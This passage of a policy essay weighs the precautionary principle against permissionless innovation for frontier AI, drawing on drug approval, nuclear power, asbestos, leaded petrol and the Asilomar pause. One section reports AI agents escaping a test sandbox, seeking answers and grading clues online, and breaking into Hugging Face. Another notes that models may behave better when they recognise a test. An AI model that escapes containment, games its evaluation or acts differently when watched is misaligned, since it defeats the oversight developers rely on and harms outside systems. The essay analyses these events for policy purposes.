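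The economist Joshua Gans reverses that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). In his model, the chance of discovering that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that uses it. Nobody learns anything if nobody uses AI, while use by half the economy gives a 50% chance of discovering any harm within the first of two periods.

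Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a period if the whole economy uses it, but also does damage of 30 a period if it is harmful. Without any prospect of learning, society should use it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period on either side of that line, if both periods count equally:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
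|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |

If a technology has a 35 percent chance of being harmful, using it fully in the first period has an expected loss of 0.5. But full use also shows whether it is harmful, which gives the second period an expected value of 6.5 if society can stop using a harmful technology. If society cannot stop, it should begin with partial adoption. In that case, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more careful and a pessimist more willing to experiment.

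Gans also considers what happens if researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory. Society then has no reason to adopt AI sooner to learn about it, and if adoption is irreversible, an optimist should delay some of it. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about where information about the harm comes from.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when test conditions resemble those outside the laboratory, as they often do for drugs and physical products, but are less useful when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but affect people differently once everyone uses it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes the case for learning by doing much further. In an interview that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote in a paper on AI regulation, he said the only appropriate way to address AI's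 risks is to "ship product and learn".

That advice fits frequent harms that are smaller when use is limited, which is also where Wildavsky's trial and error works best. In Gans's model, damage is proportional to adoption, so a small start can do only a little damage. The model does not cover cases where a trial could cause the whole loss.

Using a model also reveals little about its risk of rare disasters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is of a kind that causes a catastrophe once every 100 years on average. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower that chance only to about 9 percent. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2024) warns that when harms are sudden and extreme, the absence of disaster can make developers just optimistic enough to continue when society would be better off if they stopped. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) combines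 learning by doing with learning by waiting and derives a cap on how fast a developer may scale up.

Governments can also make AI adoption easier to reverse. In a commentary adapted from a lecture, Gans (2024) suggests institutional reforms for this purpose. For example, a hospital that adopts AI for scheduling could keep enough trained staff to run the old system for a while. Gans also recommends public funding for alternative AI designs, since discovering a flaw in the dominant design helps less if nothing can replace it.

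### Testing, approval and liability

If a limited trial is worthwhile, someone must decide how large it should be and what happens afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that when tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability for harm comes close to the best possible outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage. Neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own.

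In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different conclusion. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. Liability then falls short, as in Shavell's model, because developers that underestimate the harm also underestimate what they would have to pay for it. Charging for the expected harm in advance is also difficult, because the right charge depends on the developer's beliefs, and developers could lower it by pretending to be more worried than they are.

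The 2026 version therefore recommends limiting use directly. If the risk is high enough, the regulator caps the number of test users, then approves or withdraws the product depending on the results. This works whatever the developer believes, but the regulator needs a sound estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks. They say that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would do this.

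These results hold only if the regulator can withdraw the product after the trial. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should skip testing and allow only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. They reach this conclusion by giving the second period no weight. That assumption is too strong for a case like the one-tenth trial above, which may do permanent damage but still lets the government learn whether to allow the other nine-tenths. The assumption fits a trial that cannot stay small, such as one in which users can copy the model and pass it on.

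### Restrictions that are hard to undo

In the two-period example, the government lifts its restriction as soon as the evidence shows that the technology is safe. Real restrictions may last longer because, as Dickinson noted, statutes are hard to repeal. If there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that a restriction would stay in place regardless of the evidence, waiting is worth less than 8 and the government should allow full use now.

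Restriction has other permanent costs. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, especially when the policy requires equipment that has only one use. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who makes a similar point about pollution controls. A country that builds them and then learns that the pollution is harmless cannot immediately get its money back. AI companies would face the same problem if they had to rebuild their data centres to meet a safety rule. Quasi-option value would then be a reason to delay the rule until people knew whether it was necessary.

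A ban can also cause skills to be lost. If training large models were banned for ten years, many of the engineers who know how to do it would move to other work. Some of their knowledge is not written down, so lifting the ban would not restore it at once. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage inventors. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Some of the missing inventions may have come later, but patients who needed them sooner went without them.

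The most serious irreversible harm from waiting is the deaths that occur during the delay, which Bostrom's calculation counts. These deaths are as permanent as deaths in an AI disaster. But a government can end a delay and prevent further deaths once it learns that the technology is safe, while it may be unable to end a disaster. Quasi-option value comes from this ability to change course. Deaths during the delay are counted separately, as part of what society gives up by waiting. If counting them raised the value of a safe technology from 10 to 12 a period, full use now would again be better than waiting.

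How legislators write a restriction affects whether anyone learns anything while it is in force. If a ban on using a technology also stops research into its dangers, waiting is worth 0 in the example instead of 9. An exemption for research would avoid this, provided the research itself could not cause the disaster. An expiry date also has to allow enough time for the research. If the restriction lapsed before anyone had learned anything and full use followed, the policy would be worth −1, because society would lose the first period's benefits and still face the full risk.

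## What earlier technologies show about mistaken bans and mistaken approvals

Governments have often been wrong both to restrict technologies and to permit them. The best evidence on mistaken restriction concerns medicines, because regulators approve them one at a time and economists can count how many reach patients. The fullest account of mistaken permission is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Researchers did not choose any of these cases at random, which limits what we can learn about AI from them.

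### Drug approval after 1962

From 1938, an American company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, the company could start selling. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, objected to the application for a sedative called thalidomide because the safety data were poor. While she waited for better data, doctors in Europe found that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Although the 1938 rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market, Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

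In 1973, Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, published an influential estimate of the law's cost. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without it, and valued the missing drugs by what patients would have paid for them. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he found that the law halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He put the net cost of preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year. He also found that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen.

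That last finding is doubtful. Peltzman inferred effectiveness largely from the market, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. But a doctor who treats a few dozen people often can't tell whether a drug works, since many patients would have recovered anyway. When the FDA had expert panels review more than 3,000 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it classed about a third as ineffective.

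The American law requiring proof of effectiveness did not cause all of the decline in new drugs. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and roughly threefold in Britain, which did not require such proof until the 1970s. The comparison suggests that the American law about doubled the research cost of a new drug, as Peltzman thought, and that something else caused the rest of the decline.

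Critics called the resulting delay "drug lag". Their favourite example was beta blockers, which help people survive after a heart attack. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution protected patients from that harm, but it also delayed access to safer beta blockers that did save many lives. The FDA did not approve one for heart attack survivors until 1981.

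In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues measured the harm from both mistakes in years of life. They studied a 1992 law that charges drug companies fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers and decide faster. They estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Extra reviewers can reduce both kinds of error, but a deadline may bring some back.

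Mulligan (2021) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that many patients who can't get an approved drug turn to unsafe or ineffective treatments outside the FDA's control, and argues that cost-benefit studies should count this harm.

Like a drug, a frontier model can be tested by outsiders before release, and the cost of testing favours large companies. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in big multinationals as regulation tightened. But a drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, so the history of drug approval is a better guide to hosted chatbots that give medical advice than to open-weight models that could help someone make a weapon to use on others.

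### Nuclear power

A country that builds a coal plant instead of a nuclear reactor avoids a small chance of a nuclear accident but accepts a steady number of deaths from air pollution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the world's reactors had prevented about 1.84 million such deaths since 1971.

Reactor closures give more direct evidence, because researchers can compare the same country before and after. Germany shut much of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution, mostly from coal, killed about 1,100 people a year. Japan also closed reactors, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that at least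 1,280 more people died between 2011 and 2014 because higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though many more people died from the evacuation.

The number of reactors that regulation prevented is harder to estimate. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 *Late lessons* volume, reports that utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and a recession had cut the growth in demand for electricity. These deferrals came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to which many people date the end of American reactor construction.

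Construction costs also rose much faster in the United States than in most other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Regulation is one reason for the difference. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. The effects of regulation are difficult to separate from indirect costs, because a rule that changes during construction also creates work for engineers and supervisors.

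Hansen and Tickner deny that the halt in American nuclear plant construction was a response to a false alarm. They say critics define the risk too narrowly, and they count radioactive waste and the high price of nuclear electricity as well as accidents. But they mention the country's dependence on fossil fuels without counting the deaths it caused, so their definition is also too narrow.

The nuclear example applies to AI when a model would replace something that already kills people, such as bad driving or missed diagnoses. The example doesn't help much with a model that writes software, because no one could measure deaths from withholding it in the same way.

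### Golden rice and other modified crops

Golden rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists in Switzerland and Germany published the first version in 2000, but the Philippines did not allow farmers to grow it commercially until 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024, partly because it saw no scientific consensus on the rice's safety. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade.

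They assume Indian farmers could have planted the rice from 2002. The version that existed then contained little beta-carotene. A much richer one followed in 2005, but a variety tested in the Philippines some years later yielded less than ordinary rice. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeding problems like these, not activists, had kept golden rice out of the fields. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, mostly blames regulation. Both explanations could be partly right, since strict rules on field trials also slow breeding.

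For modified crops in general, the evidence is better because countries chose different defaults. American farmers have grown them on a large scale since 1996, while the European Union has allowed hardly any to be grown. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that modified crops were more dangerous to human health than conventional ones. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, the crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. This suggests that European caution was costly, at least for farmers.

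The 2013 *Late lessons* volume, by contrast, warned that genetically modified crops might become another hazard recognized too late, according to the Nature Institute. The warning was based less on evidence of harm than on the view that regulators were repeating the weak risk assessments that had preceded the asbestos disaster. That is a reason to improve the assessments, but it is weak evidence that the crops are dangerous, given decades of widespread use.

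Europe could wait and learn from American experience because any damage would probably have appeared in America first. Countries can do the same with many uses of AI. A hospital in Lyon can find out how a scheduling system worked in Ohio before buying it. But a country cannot avoid the risk by waiting if a model released elsewhere can attack computers worldwide.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

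The *Late lessons* reports compare the date of the first credible warning with the date governments acted. In three of the best-known cases, the gap ranged from 13 years to a century.

| | Early warning | First response | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos (Britain)** | 1898 | Dust rules, 1931 | Ban, 1999 |
| **Leaded petrol (United States)** | 1922 | Temporary halt in sales, 1925 | Off the market by 1986 |
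| **Ozone-depleting chemicals** | 1974 | US ban in aerosols, 1977 | International treaty, 1987 |

Asbestos is a fireproof mineral whose dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who described the jagged particles and the injuries they caused. The government did not survey the workers until about 1930, when it found lung disease in 66 percent of those with at least 20 years in the industry. The resulting rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions in 37 years. In 2001, researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in western Europe over the next 35 years.

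The long delay between exposure and disease helped asbestos companies deflect evidence of harm. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, appears about 40 years after first exposure. By the time researchers could show that past dust levels had killed people, factories had become cleaner, and companies could claim that conditions were now safe. Nobody could disprove that claim for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

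Part of this problem could recur with AI, because developers replace their models so often that they can dismiss evidence about an old model as irrelevant to the new one. But many harms from AI, such as a break-in to a hospital's computers, appear within days. Asbestos is a better comparison for slow effects, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

Banning asbestos earlier would have saved many lives. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a ban in 1965, when most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have prevented 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected cases of disease. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigns against such hazards, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, so there is no doubt that an earlier ban would have reduced disease. Lawsuits came too late to replace regulation.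 American and Canadian insurers had refused to cover asbestos workers by 1918, but the largest producer, Johns Manville, did not seek bankruptcy protection from the claims against it until 1982.

Leaded petrol shows the danger of short pauses. General Motors adopted a lead compound in the 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how workers making the compound hallucinated and died in 1924, after which New York banned the fuel. At a conference the next year, Yandell Henderson of Yale predicted that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee investigated.

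The committee spent seven months studying 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and strongly urged the government to continue the research, but the government never did. For the next 40 years, the lead and car companies paid for all the studies of the compound. The pause therefore ended before anyone could have detected harm that develops slowly, and the permission that followed had no review date.

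Lead lowers children's intelligence even in small amounts. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* estimates that when petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre, this damage cost the European Union 4 to 6 percent of GDP a year. Most of that sum is income that children would lose as adults, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. The agency used 1.4 percent a year, while earlier American studies used 10 percent. Unlike frontier AI, leaded petrol had an obvious substitute. Oil companies could have used alcohol to prevent engine knocking, so society gained little in return for the damage.

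Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed the lead additive, also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. CFCs neither burn nor poison people, so they passed the obvious safety tests. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Developers who test an AI model only for known dangers could make a similar mistake.

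The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans before anyone had found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985. Governments agreed on a treaty two years later. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, ozone treaties will have prevented 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States by 2100. SciTechDaily reports that scientists still don't expect the ozone layer to recover until about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

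Ozone is the best of these cases for the weak precautionary principle, since governments took cheap measures based on a good theory and then tightened them as evidence arrived. It was also unusually easy, because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could sell substitutes. Only a few companies build frontier AI models too, but if a treaty restricted those models, the companies would have little to sell instead.

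### The search for false alarms

The 14 cases in the first *Late lessons* volume are all mistaken permissions. The editors chose well-known hazards, and most of the authors had worked on the hazard they wrote about. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none convincing enough to include. A collection of notorious failures can show how governments ignore warnings, but not how often warnings are right, because it leaves out warnings that proved wrong.

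Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, then consulted scientific reviews of each. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. They classified the cases as follows:

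| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Precaution created a different risk | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

Only two of the four false positives restricted a product. These were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin and the FDA's reluctance to allow irradiated food. The third was a decision to plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned. In the fourth, the US government vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By December it had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease appeared to be more common among vaccinated people.

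Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. They did not count false negatives, so their method can't support this comparison. They started from a list of alleged false positives, so they can't say what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken either. Excluding the 32 uncertain cases, 4 of the 32 regulatory actions classified as either real risks or false positives were false positives, or 1 in 8. If half of the uncertain cases turned out to be false positives, the share would be 20 out of 64, or nearly 1 in 3.

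The classification also favours precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm. Cox argued that it sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. Some entries in the 2013 table support the complaint. The table lists monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for example, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

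Requiring that a regulator acted excludes mistakes made through the courts. The table lists Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, as an alarm without regulation. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming it caused birth defects, although studies did not support the claims. American women went without the drug for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

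A more basic problem is that a product which never reaches the market rarely produces enough evidence of safety to meet the test. Peltzman's missing drugs don't appear among the 88 cases, because nobody knows which drugs they were.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that used DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

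The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, they recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976.

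Researchers then tested the danger. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special approval. The FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

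In hindsight, the early rules were stricter than they needed to be. But nobody knew this in 1974, and the harm was small because the strictest limits did not last long. The case resembles the best outcome in the two-period example, in which the government learns the truth by waiting and then lifts the restriction. It also shows that restrictions don't always become entrenched. The guidelines were easier to change than a statute would have been, and the scientists who had asked for them were among those pressing for looser ones.

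Frontier AI shares some of these advantages, since a few organisations do the most advanced work and many of their researchers have asked for caution. But most of the biologists depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money. AI developers depend on investors and customers, who mostly want them to move faster. Berg warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for an agreement like Asilomar. The biologists could also test their main fear on mice, while nobody has an equally convincing test of whether a future AI system would escape human control.

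Anyone willing to work in secret could ignore the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was expanding a hidden biological weapons programme that would use the new methods. A voluntary halt among AI companies would have the same weakness.

### Disasters that leave no record

Workers at British asbestos plants used to tell Gee, then a union safety adviser, about the healthy old men who came to the annual pensioners' party. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the workers whose deaths proved the danger could not attend. Any historical argument about human extinction has the same defect, because a society that can study its past technologies must have survived all of them so far.

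Suppose a thousand civilisations each develop ten technologies, and every technology has a 10 percent chance of wiping out its makers. About 350 will survive. Historians in all 350 will find that every alarm about extinction was false, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is any evidence that the risks were low. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, ten harmless technologies in a row are statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 26 percent from each.

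The historical record is much more useful for judging ordinary harms than for judging the risk of extinction. It gives good reason to expect that governments will respond slowly to evidence of gradual harm and overlook the benefits of products they keep off the market. Past mistaken fears about human survival don't establish that AI is safe, nor are the many ignored warnings about asbestos or lead evidence that AI could kill everyone. To estimate that risk, researchers have to study AI systems themselves, including any smaller accidents whose causes could also produce a larger one.

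## Whether frontier AI meets the test for an exception

Advocates of permissionless innovation accept that some technologies are too dangerous to allow by default. In the 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer reserved the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Thierer thought autonomous weapons met this test and some police uses of algorithmic profiling might, but most AI systems had little in common with a hand grenade or a ticking time bomb. If frontier AI also meets the test, strict controls on it would be consistent with permissionless innovation.

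### Any of the conditions, or all of them

Whether frontier AI meets the test depends largely on the word "or", which determines whether a harm must meet just one of the six conditions or all of them. If one is enough, hardly anything fails, since even a kitchen knife threatens life and limb and a burst pipe does tangible and immediate damage. Requiring all six would exclude almost everything, including asbestos, because the cancer takes decades to appear, and nuclear power, because a meltdown is not highly probable. Yet Thierer lists nuclear technology among those that governments must limit. If each condition held for half of all technologies, independently of the others, the first reading would allow extreme controls on 63 technologies in 64, and the second on only 1 in 64.

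Thierer's later wording favours the second reading. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, the harm must be "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic" before there are "higher grounds" for some variant of the precautionary principle. Taken literally, this still leaves room for mild precautions against a harm that meets four of the five conditions. Other writers paraphrase the test more briefly in two R Street Institute pieces. *Our Gutenberg Moment* says Thierer would act when harms are "real and knowable", and *The high price of regulating AI* says he would act when a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". Neither paraphrase mentions how large the harm is or whether it is reversible.

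Requiring every condition at once is a serious flaw because it prevents a regulator from weighing probability against severity. A 5 percent chance of killing everyone would not qualify for an exception, since 5 percent is not "highly probable". Max More's proactionary principle avoids this flaw because under it restrictions should be proportional to both the probability and the severity of harm.

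In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) conceded that more ex ante limits "may eventually become more necessary", but wanted governments to try existing remedies first. Two months later, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) addressed the fear that superintelligence might threaten humanity's survival, and recommended continuous communication and coordination among countries and developers.

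### Experiments that escaped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI had given unreleased models a set of cybersecurity problems to solve inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep software off the open internet. Instead, the models looked online for the answers and for clues about how OpenAI would grade them. They had plenty of time and computing power to find a way out of the sandbox, and nobody was monitoring them. Other experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and by late September the companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

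The harm to Hugging Face was tangible and immediate but far from catastrophic. It happened before the models were released, so an approval process that began at release would not have prevented it. The causes were mundane, and MacCarthy and Beier think better sandboxes might have contained these models, though they doubt that any existing sandbox could hold a sufficiently powerful model that was trying to escape.

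Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The rest may be much harder, because a system trying to take over would have to keep running after people noticed it, acquire far more computing power and defeat organised resistance. Breaking into one company is weak evidence that a system could do all that, but it shows that a developer can lose control of its agents without noticing.

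### Attacks by people using AI

People also misuse AI on purpose. Barrett (2026) notes in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that in September Anthropic published a report on criminals and state-sponsored groups that had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. This is good evidence that people try to make weapons with AI, but weaker evidence that they will succeed, since a design can still fail when someone tries to build it.

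Hackers have fewer practical obstacles because they need only software. But the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) describes AI as speeding up both attackers and defenders rather than creating a new kind of danger. The flaws that AI finds were already in the software, and defenders still have to repair them before somebody exploits them.

The gap between restricted and public models may also be smaller than the alarm over Mythos suggested. CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, measures how well AI agents can reproduce real software flaws. An early version of Mythos scored 83.1 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was already on sale to the public, scored 66.6 percent. But reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, so these scores may understate what Mythos added.

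The R Street Institute concludes that restricting advanced models hurts defenders rather than attackers. Attackers will keep looking for tools whatever the United States does, while banks, hospitals and utilities remain vulnerable until they get access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 50 organisations and grew to 200, which leaves out nearly every hospital. This is a good argument for widening such programmes quickly, but defenders must also repair the many flaws they find, and an attacker may need only one.

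### What nobody can recall

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, and users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. On June 13, a day after the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.2. It performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026). If open models stay this close, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may soon be available for anyone to download.

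An irreversible release does not always cause irreversible harm. Once a hospital has repaired a software flaw, nobody can use a model to exploit that flaw there, however many copies of the model exist. A model that helped someone make a new virus would be much worse, since nobody can protect billions of people as quickly as a hospital can fix software. The first open model with a dangerous ability also adds far more to what criminals can do than the tenth.

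*Model Panic* cites the speed of open models as a reason not to restrict access, because restricting one model does not contain the ability. The R Street Institute's essay on cybersecurity supports this with a test by Aisle, a security start-up. Aisle gave eight open models code in which Mythos had found a serious flaw, and all eight detected it. One was tiny and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes.

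Aisle's test was easier than Mythos's task, because Aisle gave the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find it in a much larger program. Even a short head start is useful if defenders use it to repair software. The argument is stronger as an objection to a purely American restriction, which would not bind Zhipu. Most of the industry opposes limits on open weights. Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, reports that in July Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights, and that OpenAI and Google signed it after some hesitation but Anthropic did not.

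### How probable a catastrophe is

Experts disagree too widely about the chance of catastrophe to settle whether it is "highly probable". In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower estimates. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

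None of these medians is high enough to count as "highly probable". But with 8 billion people alive, even a 0.38 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. That probability is far higher than the one in a trillion in Pascal's mugging, and a regulator could not reasonably ignore the risk if the estimate were sound.

Some people at the leading companies are much more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Barrett suspects that executives who talk this way are trying to misdirect the public, and advises readers not to take them at face value. That warning is reasonable for executives, but it applies less to Jacob Coxon, who gave up a research job at Anthropic in September to say that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

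The companies' formal assessments are less alarming. In its sabotage risk reports, for example, Anthropic estimated a very low risk that the models it assessed would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Such assessments rely partly on tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The assessments also cover only existing models, while Hubinger and Coxon were worried about those of the next few years.

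The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which draws on about a hundred experts, does not give a single probability for loss of control over AI. According to its 2025 edition, some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it deserved attention mainly because it would be so severe. The evidence on biological weapons has become more worrying. In a 2024 RAND experiment, access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. According to the report's 2026 edition, several developers later added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

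The estimates may also leave out some dangers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that regulators assessing a drug usually know what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and only have to find out how often it happens. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the harms, so nobody can give each one a probability. The researchers propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that independent insurance experts then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack with a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The method could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague story may look much less likely once somebody has to explain each step.

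The evidence gives no single harm that clearly meets all five conditions in Thierer's interview:

| | AI-assisted cyberattacks | A pandemic engineered with AI | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highly probable** | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Tangible** | Yes | Attempts at misuse | Small incidents |
| **Immediate** | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Irreversible** | Usually not | Yes | Yes, in the worst case |
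| **Catastrophic** | Not so far | Yes | Yes, in the worst case |

All three of these harms would pass under the 2022 wording but fail under the later one. The two worst would fail mainly because nobody can show that they are likely or close, and by the time anybody could, it might be too late to prevent them.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

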